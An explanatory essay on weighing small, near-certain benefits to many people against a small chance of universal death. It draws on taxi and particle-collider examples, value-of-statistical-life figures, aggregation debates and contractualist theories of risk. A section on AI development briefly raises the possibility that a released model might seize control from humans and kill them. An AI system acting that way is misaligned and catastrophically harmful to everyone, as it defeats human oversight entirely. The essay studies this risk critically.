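# Weighing many small, certain benefits against a small chance of catastrophe

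## What is being traded when many gain a little and everyone might die?

Some acts bring a modest and nearly certain gain to a great many people but also carry some chance of killing everybody. Philosophers, economists and regulators have studied when such acts are justified, often with different cases in mind, such as pollution, road safety, particle colliders, nuclear weapons and, more recently, the development of AI systems more capable than people. They disagree mostly about whether small gains to different people can together outweigh a death, how much a small probability of an enormous loss should count, whether the interests of people not yet born count, and whether welfare (how well a life goes for the person living it) matters less when it comes later.

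*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no.

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 1% chance of a fatal crash, a passenger with forty years left to live would lose nearly five months in expectation and gain five minutes. The jump would break even only if the chance of a crash were about one in four million. Häggström does not demand zero risk, and he would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of killing him, since crossing any street is far more dangerous.

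The benefit of a taxi can be counted in minutes, but a technology that might make lives both longer and better needs a unit that combines length and quality of life. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. The *Glossary* of NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, equates one QALY with a year in perfect health. An analyst estimates the years a patient has left after a treatment and weights each by a quality score between 0 and 1, so ten years at 0.7 come to seven QALYs.

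### When the number of people matters

In general terms, *n* people each gain an amount *b* for certain, and with probability *p* all of them lose *L*. The total gain is *nb* and the expected total loss is *pnL*. The act has positive expected value when

*nb* > *pnL*, which is the same as *b* > *pL*.

So long as the people who gain are the people who might die, the number of people doesn't affect whether the trade is worth making. If the jump is a bad bargain for one passenger, it is an equally bad bargain for eight billion, and the same holds for a good bargain. Pointing to the billions who would benefit or the billions who might die therefore adds nothing to the case for or against an act.

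The taxi passengers collect their five minutes only if they survive, so strictly they should compare (1 − *p*)*b* with *pL*. This correction is negligible at a risk of one in a million, but at a risk of 20% the gain has to exceed a quarter of the loss instead of a fifth. A passenger of ninety also has fewer years to lose than a child, so in a mixed population *b* and *L* are averages, and a trade that is good on average can be bad for some passengers.

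Multiplying *b* by *n* is also valid only if small benefits to different people add up, which many philosophers deny. In this special case the answer depends little on whether they do, because each person can compare *b* with *pL* for themselves and reach the same answer.

Häggström lists three ways in which releasing a powerful AI system differs from jumping the bridge: nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of disaster, the stakes are vastly larger on both sides, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three call for even more restraint than in the taxi case. The larger stakes only partly support this. Moving from four lives to eight billion doesn't change how the benefits compare with the risk, and a useful AI system may be worth much more to each person than saving five minutes.

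People easily multiply one side of the comparison by the number of people affected and forget to do the same for the other. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, on the safety of a particle collider, examines a bound of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> that physicists had put on the chance of catastrophe. For one person, that is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. Across the six billion people then alive, it comes to 120 expected deaths, and the paper holds that a risk of this kind is negligible only when expected deaths are considerably below one. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them requires knowing what the experiment was worth to those six billion people, most of whom stood to gain very little.

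The number of people matters again if a further *m* bystanders face the loss but gain nothing. The condition becomes *nb* > *p*(*n* + *m*)*L*, or *b* > *p*(1 + *m*/*n*)*L*, so every bystander raises the gain that each beneficiary must receive for the total to be positive. Bystanders are common in ordinary regulation. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman 2026) describes people who fish for their own food downstream of a meat-processing plant and eat shellfish contaminated by its chemicals. They may never buy the plant's products. Residents of a state downwind of a power station are in the same position, as are people abroad affected by warming to which methane from American landfills contributes.

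People who do not yet exist would be by far the largest group of bystanders, if they count. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If we use that figure instead of today's eight billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives rather than 8,000, and the highest acceptable probability falls by a factor of more than a million. If the choice is between having a technology now and having it somewhat later, later generations would inherit it either way, so the gain from haste goes mainly to people alive in the meantime. How much weight the expected loss deserves depends heavily on a separate question, which is whether someone who is never born has lost anything.

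### The price of a risk

Comparing *b* with *pL* when *b* is money requires a price for a chance of death. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the coming year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Most of the evidence comes from labour markets, where employers pay more for dangerous work.

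Official figures for the value of a statistical life vary, and they rise with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The round figure of $10 million makes the arithmetic easy.

| Chance that everyone dies | Price to each person | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
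|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | 8 |
| 1 in a million | $10 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | 80 million |

The result for the taxi is much the same as before. If the passengers' time is worth $20 an hour, five minutes are worth $1.67, and the jump breaks even at a risk of about one in six million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) builds on the bottom row. The price of $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which he puts at around $85,000. It can reasonably exceed a year's output because it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of national output a year. The figure is this high even though it counts only the lives of people who already exist. It also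 implies that a technology with a 1% risk of killing everyone must be worth at least $100,000 to the average American to justify that risk.

Economists work out the value of a statistical life from tiny risks, so it may not hold for larger ones. EPA rules typically change a person's annual risk by up to 1 in 1,000, and the table's 1% row is ten times that. Someone who accepts $10 to bear a one-in-a-million risk of death will not accept $10 million for certain death. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a collider in court, reports that willingness to pay does not seem to be proportional to the probability. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote on catastrophes, conjectured that people might ask for no compensation at all for truly minute risks. If so, the top rows of the table are too high and the bottom row is probably too low. The article rejects Posner's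 adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely its loss, and multiplies a flat $5 million by six billion people to get $30 quadrillion. It then prices every year of life that a population of that size would live over the next five billion years. Counting those future lives multiplies the total by about 130 million, a far larger change than any dispute over the value of a statistical life would make.

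The dollar figures are also American, and a farmer in a poor country could not pay $100,000 to avoid any risk. Jones offers a measure that is easier to apply elsewhere, years of consumption. The $10 million is around 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 1.8 years of consumption. Applying this worldwide assumes that the ratio of 180 holds elsewhere. Waisman's objection is more basic. A regulator who values a life at $10 million will reject a $12 million rule that saves one, even if the person who would be saved gains nothing from the activity behind the risk. Waisman argues that in such cases the method misjudges the effect on overall well-being and ignores who bears the risk and who pays. The fishers downstream are not making a trade of their own, as someone does when weighing a job's wage against its dangers.

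### Deaths one by one and deaths together

Suppose that each of eight billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the risks are independent, like those of separate car journeys, the number of deaths will almost surely be within a few hundred of 8,000, and the chance that everyone dies is negligible. If the risk is shared, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's chance of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

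Comparing *b* with *pL* does not distinguish these situations, so anyone who thinks they differ morally must appeal to something more than expected deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another when the average is the same but the deaths are more bunched. They define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less bunched distribution. Forecasters often use "catastrophe" differently, to mean an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a few years. Extinction differs from a catastrophe with survivors because no recovery can follow.

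The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose example Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares three problems. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million, about two-thirds of all Americans. Each has 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the third first because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. The collider paper similarly uses the principle that rational people are averse to risk to argue that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad for society as one.

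But bunching is not always worse. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each member has the same chance of survival however they split up. Schelling would have them fly together, since that nearly eliminates the chance that some would survive to mourn the others. Taken to the limit, this reasoning counts in favour of the shared risk, because extinction leaves no one bereaved. Few people would find that very comforting, which suggests that they object to extinction for some reason other than grief, perhaps the size of the loss or everything that would have come afterwards.

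Distributing risk more fairly can also make a catastrophe more likely. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a planner who can protect two of three buildings completely or spread the same resources evenly over all three. Under the first plan, exactly one building falls in an earthquake. Under the second, each building has a one-in-three chance of falling, and depending on how the failures are linked, the result might still be exactly one collapse, or it might be a one-in-three chance that all three fall together. The paper builds on Ralph Keeney's 1980 proof that when individual risks are independent, distributing them more equally always widens the spread of total deaths. A shared risk of extinction is the extreme case, because everyone faces the same danger and either everyone dies or no one does. Concern for equal risks therefore gives no reason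 to object to it, even though someone averse to catastrophe could hardly find anything worse.

Surveys give catastrophe aversion less support than one might expect. Of nineteen results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, thirteen show people preferring the option in which deaths are more bunched together, three show the opposite and three are mixed. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% of subjects chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people dying, and 72% chose the sure result when they were described as people being saved. The questions were hypothetical and most of the studies put fewer than a thousand lives at stake, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would or should regard a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying.

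### AI development as a trade of this kind

In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, Häggström cast the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the taxi driver. The release would give many millions of customers a useful product, but there was some chance that the model would be able and inclined to take control from humans, and might kill them all. Häggström takes this danger seriously because machines far more capable than people look possible, perhaps soon, and such a machine may have goals at odds with human welfare unless developers make sure it doesn't. Jones adds the danger of misuse, such as an AI system helping someone design a virus worse than smallpox. A single failure of either kind could reach everyone.

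The Manhattan Project faced a similar trade before the first nuclear test in July 1945, when its physicists studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wrote that more work was highly desirable, and the project went ahead. Ignition was in fact impossible, so the probability they worried about reflected only their ignorance. Much of the probability in the AI case may be of the same kind. Unlike the test, however, the AI trade recurs with every new model. Häggström therefore warns against applying one tolerable risk figure to each release. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving thirty-five of them would be slightly below 50%.

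Describing AI development as a small, certain gain set against a small chance of ruin assumes three things, each open to dispute. The first is that the benefits are certain. People already use these systems, but cures for cancer and nearly free clean energy, which Jones mentions as possibilities, are forecasts, and Häggström expects upheaval in every part of the labour market even if all goes well. The second is that the benefits are small. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies this, comparing the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In that comparison, *b* is measured in years of life, like *L*. A technology that doubled everyone's remaining years would be worth any risk below one half, if only the living count and all their years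 count equally. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. The third assumption is that the chance of catastrophe is small. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, which is high enough to cause alarm without a special theory of tiny probabilities.

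## Can enough small benefits outweigh one death?

In the taxi, each passenger could weigh five minutes saved against their own chance of dying. When one person bears the loss and others get the gains, nobody can make that comparison for themselves, so the answer depends on whether gains to different people add up. T. M. Scanlon devised the best-known test case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Dougherty's retelling (*Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, 2013), a worker has fallen onto electric cables in a television studio and is in agony. Turning off the power would save him, but billions of people would miss the climax of the World Cup final.

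Scanlon would turn off the power, and he offers the case as a counterexample to theories that add up gains and losses across people. The worker, whom Scanlon calls Jones, is in pain but not dying, so Dougherty also describes a case in which a life is at stake. You have only enough fuel to reach one of two islands, and you can either save Jones's life on one or cure the headaches of a billion people on the other. Neither case involves risk, because everyone knows who will suffer what.

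### Three answers to the transmitter room

A full aggregator adds up every gain and loss and chooses the option with the best total. On this view, if Jones's agony is a million times as bad as missing the end of a match, the power should stay on when the audience exceeds a million. The argument for the view is that everyone's welfare counts equally, even when they have little at stake. The view also gives the simplest explanation of why a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five should save the five. A full aggregator can still give Jones some priority. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, might count his pain fifty times over, but that would only raise the necessary audience to fifty million.

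John Rawls objected that this kind of reasoning fails to take seriously the separateness of persons. Someone who endures a painful operation to gain many better years is compensated for the pain, but Jones gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. No one suffers a billion disappointments either, since each viewer misses the end of only one match. Those who reject aggregation altogether therefore compare Jones's claim (the reason to help him for his own sake) with each viewer's claim separately, and Jones's is stronger than any of them.

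Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Each person must object on their own behalf, and people may not pool their objections. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still grounds morality in each person's own reasons, though he now thinks his original formulation has serious problems.

One such problem is that numbers sometimes do seem to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Every swimmer will drown without help, so all six have equally strong claims, and none of the five can cite the other four as a reason on their own behalf. The philosopher John Taurek accepted that the larger number gives no reason to save the five, and would toss a coin.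 Scanlon wanted to save the five. He argued that one claim on each rock cancels out, and that tossing a coin would then treat the remaining four people as if they weren't there. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that a weighted lottery would also let each person make a difference, for instance by giving the larger group a five-in-six chance. Scanlon later said he had not believed that he had solved the problem.

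Claims cancel out only if they are equal, and often they aren't. Derek Parfit compared sparing one person a hundred years of agony with sparing a million people a hundred years less a day each. The one person has the strongest individual claim, yet it seems wrong to leave a million people in agony to spare one. In another of Parfit's cases, everyone will die at thirty unless we act. We can give one woman, Blue, forty more years, or give her and a million others five more years each. If we compare claims one by one, Blue should get the forty years and the others should go without a total of five million years. Parfit thinks this is clearly false.

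Defenders of limited aggregation want numbers to count for the swimmers but not for the football. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, begins with two common judgements. We should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but we should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His rule, which Tomlin (2017) sets out in *On Limited Aggregation*, works like this:

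1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more they would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough beside the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. Irrelevant claims count for nothing, however many there are.
4. One adds up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and helps the side with the larger sum.

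Philosophers call this the relevance view, and Mann (2026) defends a version of it. The second step needs a way to decide which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve's test is whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it first. You may not treat your own headache instead of saving a stranger's life, but you may perhaps save the use of your own legs. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2017) gives a related rationale, which is that a claim counts if we could sympathise with the person's wish to give it priority.

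Zhang objects that permission to favour yourself depends on things unrelated to how serious the harm is. Suppose many people have each promised to save B's life even if it means losing both arms. None of them may now choose their own arms over B's life, but a third party who must choose between B's life and all those arms should surely take the arms into account.

Zhang prefers to explain relevance by the value of life. A collector who wants a $900 stamp could get the money by hastening the death of a rich uncle. Zhang holds that improving the collection is no reason at all to do so, rather than a weak reason that the uncle's life outweighs. Likewise, a headache ordinarily gives us a reason to act, but not when a life is at stake. This view fits the separateness of persons better than one might expect. Zhang argues that each person has their own reason, based on being given equal consideration,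 to want a rule under which the number of relevant claims matters, so the case for adopting the rule doesn't itself depend on counting people.

### From a death to a headache

The spectrum argument challenges the view that numbers count for serious harms but not for slight ones. It moves from a death to a headache in steps, each replacing the previous harms with many more that are somewhat smaller. The figures for the first two steps come from Kowalczyk's *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024).

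1. A thousand lost arms are worse than one death.
2. A million lost fingers are worse than a thousand lost arms.
3. A billion broken fingers are worse than a million lost fingers.
4. A trillion headaches are worse than a billion broken fingers.
5. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third. (Philosophers call this transitivity.)

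It follows that a trillion headaches are worse than one death. The exact numbers don't matter, and anyone who thinks the step from a broken finger to a headache is too large can add smaller steps in between. Alastair Norcross reached a similar conclusion with an argument about small risks.

Full aggregators accept all five premises and therefore the conclusion, hard as it is to accept. They can soften it by pointing out that a trillion is 125 times the world's population, so if the numbers had to be this large, no actual crowd of headache sufferers could outweigh a death. Zhang also warns against the common inference that because one headache is trivial, a vast number of them together are trivial.

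People who reject all aggregation deny the first premise, since they hold that no number of lost arms is worse than one death. This keeps their ranking consistent, but they must also hold that no number of people suffering a slightly smaller harm is worse than one person suffering the larger one, as in Parfit's case of the century of agony.

The argument is hardest for defenders of limited aggregation to answer. They accept the first four premises because each compares harms close enough in seriousness for the number of people harmed to matter. They also hold that one death is worse than any number of headaches, so they can only reject transitivity. Their ranking is then circular. Enough arm injuries are worse than one death, and enough finger injuries are worse than those arm injuries, but one death is worse than the finger injuries.

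They could avoid the circle by denying one of the middle premises instead. They would then have to accept that some harm in the series is so serious that no number of cases of the next less serious harm could outweigh it. But if the series has enough steps, neighbouring harms differ very little, and it is hard to believe that one broken finger is worse than any number of slightly cleaner breaks.

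Many philosophers who oppose aggregation think that giving up transitivity is a less serious problem for their view than it seems. Dougherty notes that they object to measuring every ethical consideration on a single scale of goodness. Zhang similarly allows that curing the headaches might produce more total welfare but holds that we ought to save the life. On this approach, the circle is in what we ought to choose from each pair of options, and there is no ranking of outcomes for it to make inconsistent. That answers the charge of contradiction, but someone may still face several of the options at once and have to pick one.

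### Three islands

Kowalczyk imagines a ship's captain with medicine that three islands need. Without it, the one inhabitant of island A will die, each of the thousand people on B will lose an arm, and each of the million people on C will lose a finger. Kowalczyk assumes that losing an arm is close enough in severity to dying, and losing a finger to losing an arm, for numbers to count in those comparisons, but that losing a finger is too far from dying for them to count.

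When the captain can reach only two of the islands, limited aggregation favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. A captain who could reach any one of the three would therefore find that, whichever island they chose, another was better. The captain should clearly go to C under full aggregation and to A without aggregation.

Voorhoeve's rule does give an answer if we apply it unchanged to all three islands. The strongest claim competing with a lost finger is now that of the person who will die, so the finger claims no longer count. A thousand arms outweigh one death, and the captain should sail for B. But suppose the captain was already heading for C, believing that A was out of reach. On learning that A is within reach, the captain should turn round and go to B. The person on A dies either way, but because the captain could have saved that person, a million people each lose a finger and a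 thousand arms are saved.

A defender can reply that relevance is supposed to work this way, since what we may consider depends on who else needs help. The reply is consistent, but it makes the choice between B and C depend on someone the captain will not help. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the problems caused by this circular pattern of choice fails.

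### Adding people to both sides

Trouble also arises with only two options when people within each group face different harms. Tomlin starts with one person in group A facing a major harm and ten people in group B each facing a moderate harm, and supposes that B's claims only just prevail. Then one person facing a minor harm joins A, and a million people facing the same minor harm join B. Minor claims are relevant to moderate ones but not to major ones. The newcomer in A therefore counts, because the strongest claim in B is moderate, but the million newcomers in B don't, because the strongest claim in A is major. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the newcomer in A is enough to reverse the result, so we should now help A, even though B gained a million people and A gained only one.

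This defect looks repairable. Victor Tadros suggested that a claim too weak to count against a major one might still count against weaker claims on the same side as the major one. In Tomlin's case, one of the million minor claims in B can then cancel the minor claim in A, the rest don't count, and B wins as before.

Joe Horton thinks no repair will be enough. His *Always Aggregate* (2018) extends Tomlin's argument to every form of limited aggregation. Zhang discusses a version with the following groups.

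| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 major harm | 1,000,000 minor harms |
| Added to each group | 15 moderate harms | 15 moderate harms |

Suppose that fifteen moderate claims outweigh one major claim, and that a million minor claims outweigh fifteen moderate ones, but that minor claims don't count against a major one. If group A has one major claim and group B has a million minor claims, we should help A. If each group then gains fifteen moderate claims, we seem to have no reason to switch, because both have gained the same. Yet B's moderate claims outweigh A's major claim, and B's minor claims outweigh A's moderate ones, so it seems we should help B. Whichever group we help, we must give up a principle that seems hard to deny. Full aggregators avoid this problem because they would have helped B from the start, and Horton concludes that we should accept full aggregation.

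Zhang would switch to B. The claims of the million people facing minor harms didn't count when their only opponent faced a major harm, but they do count against the claims of the people added to A. Because of this change, Zhang thinks the principle that equal additions make no difference doesn't apply.

Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, instead proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The fifteen moderate claims in each group then cancel out, leaving one major claim against a million minor ones, and A still wins. Hart thinks this is also more respectful to those who lose, because it is better to tell someone facing paraplegia that you are saving others from paraplegia than to tell them you are saving fingers.

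Hart's rule has a drawback that, as Hart shows, every limited aggregationist view shares. Suppose that five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. It seems that the limbs and fingers together should then outweigh the death and paraplegia together. But one death outweighs a thousand lost fingers, which are not relevant to it, and a hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh five lost limbs, so the same reasoning also favours the death and paraplegia. Limited aggregationists must therefore deny that two groups that each outweigh another will always outweigh those other groups when combined.

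Hart compares this to football, where a team with the better player in every position can lose to one that plays well together. In football, though, anyone can see how the players help one another. The moral counterpart of teamwork is the claim that some harms stop counting morally when other harms are present, which a full aggregator denies.

Horton gives an example meant to show how odd the result is. One pair of buttons offers a choice between preventing the death and saving the limbs, and another offers a choice between preventing the paraplegia and saving the fingers. Someone with short arms, who must press one button after the other, should save the limbs and then the fingers. Someone who can reach both pairs at once could apparently save the life and prevent the paraplegia instead. Hart replies that arm span doesn't matter. If the buttons work independently, everyone faces two separate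 decisions. In the combined case, saving the limbs also means saving the fingers, so there is only one decision. On this reply, arm span makes no difference, but much still depends on how the options are bundled. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, similarly argues that a related challenge from Horton relies on principles about sequences of choices that we have independent grounds to reject.

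These replies show that limited aggregation can withstand Horton's argument if its defenders give up some simple principles about combining claims, but they don't show which version to adopt. Zhang and Hart start from the same judgements about lives and headaches and reach opposite verdicts in a case with only two options. A full aggregator can fairly object that these judgements were supposed to be the main support for limited aggregation, yet they settle very little. Someone who remains certain that Jones should not suffer for the sake of a football match may still prefer an incomplete theory to one that would let his suffering continue.

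### A technology that kills a few people

Suppose that a new technology saves each of eight billion people five minutes, once, and is certain to kill a few others. If a minute of convenience is worth as much as a minute of life, the gain comes to about 76,000 years, or the lives of 1,900 people who each have forty years left. A full aggregator would approve of the technology if it killed a thousand such people and oppose it if it killed three thousand. Someone who rejects all aggregation would oppose it if it killed even one person, and would do so even if it cured a billion people of paralysis. A limited aggregationist would approve of the cure for paralysis but not of the five minutes. The cases above also concern whom to help, whereas this technology kills people. Many opponents of aggregation think killing is harder to justify than failing to rescue.

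Few technologies bring only trivial benefits, and limited aggregation is harder to apply when large and small benefits are mixed. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes that we satisfy a claim much stronger than any claim on the other side, and otherwise bring about the best outcome, which may depend on full aggregation. Taken at face value, this would forbid a technology that kills one person and saves billions of people five minutes. If the technology also saved one person's arm, the victim's claim might no longer be much stronger than every opposing claim, and all the saved minutes would then count.

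Nobody in this dispute objects to adding up small benefits within one life. Scanlon insists on it, since he assesses principles by their whole effect on each person who lives under them. Five minutes a day for forty years comes to about fifty days. That is far less than the forty years a victim loses, so someone who rejects all aggregation between people would still forbid the technology. For a limited aggregationist, the answer depends on whether fifty days are close enough to forty years to count. Voorhoeve's test is whether you may keep fifty days for yourself when giving them up would save a stranger's life. If you may not, the technology is wrong even if it kills only one person. If you may, and a day of convenience counts as much as a day of life, the technology could be justified even if it killed more than twenty million.

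## What changes when the grave harm is only a risk?

Few technologies come with a list of the people they will kill. More often everyone runs a small risk, and most people accept small risks for small benefits every day. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that anyone who accepts such risks must also accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death:

1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death.
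2. It is better for five million people each to face that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day.
3. It is therefore better for one person to die than for five million people to have such headaches.

According to Dougherty, Norcross supports the first premise by imagining a deadly gas that we can direct either to kill one person or to expose five million people to the risk. Exposing the five million would kill five people on average, and the chance that nobody would die is below 1%. For the second premise, Norcross argues that someone with a headache may reasonably drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller despite the danger of the road, and that five million people could each make that trip for the same good reason.

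The conclusion follows only if "better than" is transitive, which many opponents of aggregation already deny. Dougherty therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't rank outcomes. Someone has swallowed poison, and you can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save them but leave them with a headache. The chancy one will also cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. It seems you may bring the chancy one, and if you may do so once, it seems you may do so for a different victim every day. Over a long enough series, about one victim in every billion will almost certainly die, and the rest will be free of headaches. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is also wrong to make it nearly certain. So you can't both accept the tiny risk and refuse to let one person die to spare 999,999,999 others a headache.

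Dougherty doesn't say which to give up. Rejecting all such risks would rule out lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses. Derek Parfit suggested that we may ignore a tiny chance once but not when we take it very many times. Dougherty replies with the example of someone who has left home and wonders whether the gas is on. Whether to go back on Tuesday depends on Tuesday's risk and inconvenience, not on what happened last week. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, finds an ambiguity instead. Each act may be permissible on its own even though doing all of them is not, just as two harmless acts can together break a promise that neither would break alone. The distinction is sound, but we still need an explanation of why the whole series should be wrong, because nobody's own risk grows as the line of poison victims gets longer.

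Both arguments work best when the risks are independent. If everyone shared a single risk, the gas would almost certainly kill nobody, which would make that example less persuasive. Repeating a shared risk also differs from treating a line of poison victims, because the same people face it every time and each person's total risk keeps growing.

### Prospects or outcomes

One response is to discount each person's claim by their probability of harm. On this ex ante view, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives someone a claim a thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death. On the ex post view, a harm counts in full in each possible outcome where it occurs. If someone is bound to die, that person has a strong claim even though nobody yet knows who it is.

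Contractualists such as Aaron James and Rahul Kumar have defended versions of the ex ante view. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) makes the best-known case for it, using an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and an independent 0.1% chance of death |
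| 3 | 999,000 children live in full health and 1,000 known children die |

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that a life in full health is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, so vaccine 1 gives each child 8 and vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 9.99. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick vaccine 2, and Frick holds that what is best for each child alone is right for all of them. We could tell the parents of a child who died that we had done what was best for that child, given what we knew. The ex ante view ranks vaccine 3 last because the thousand known children have no chance of surviving.

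The ex post view favours vaccine 1. About a thousand children will die under vaccine 2, just as under vaccine 3, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one whose leg is paralysed. Scanlon took an ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other* but, as Rüger notes, later changed his position and credited a draft of Frick's paper.

The ex ante view does much worse when we must choose between identified victims and victims whom chance will select. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Before the draw, each New Yorker faces only a one-in-10,000 risk, so the ex ante view implies that we should save Ted. Frick replies that claims are only part of morality and that we also have reasons to promote well-being, which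 can favour the 800. But if those reasons add up without limit, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. If they don't, Francis argues, they already provide the theory of risk we wanted, and we don't need the ex ante claims.

Health services face this choice when they divide money between treatment and prevention. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, discusses the philosopher Norman Daniels's case of five tablets that could either save Alice, who needs them all to survive, or remove a one-in-five risk of death from each of five other people. Daniels would treat Alice, although either choice saves one life on average. Kelleher denies that small individual risks weaken the case for prevention when it would avert more deaths. He also describes Tony Hope's example of rescuers trying to save a trapped miner. Each rescuer has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in a party of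 100, but only a one-in-10,000 chance in a party of 100,000. The expected number of deaths nevertheless rises from 0.1 to ten, to save one miner. The larger party is safer only for the 100 who would have gone anyway, because the other 99,900 would have been safe at home. Whether a risk is in someone's interest therefore depends on what would otherwise have happened to them.

Rüger objects that on the ex ante view, too much depends on what we happen to know. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 reinforced ones, leaving their occupants disfigured with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary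 box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should then let one hostage die. Rüger can't see how making the boxes opaque could justify that.

### Moral gridlock

The legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks neither view gives contractualists what they want. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, she argues that the ex post view would forbid nearly everything. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, about ten will die. Anyone who could foresee being among the ten would reject the vaccination programme. Someone could veto a new bridge for the same reason, a result that the philosopher John Broome called moral gridlock.

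The ex ante view avoids gridlock but, according to Fried, brings aggregation back. People who don't know how they will fare will favour whatever gives them the best prospects, and if benefits and risks are evenly spread, that is roughly what produces the greatest total. Many contractualists try to avoid both results by giving certain harms their full weight and discounting uncertain ones. Scanlon, for example, would rescue the worker in agony during the football match, but would allow a company to build new transmission towers even though some workers will probably suffer just as badly. Fried replies that no harm is completely certain, and that how certain it seems depends on how we describe the act. Giving ten million injections will almost certainly kill somebody, even though each injection is very unlikely to.

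This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that contractualism would give different practical answers from full aggregation. It is less serious for someone who mainly wants a different justification, since each person can still accept a risk for their own sake. Fried also grants that the two views can give different answers when benefits and risks are unevenly spread.

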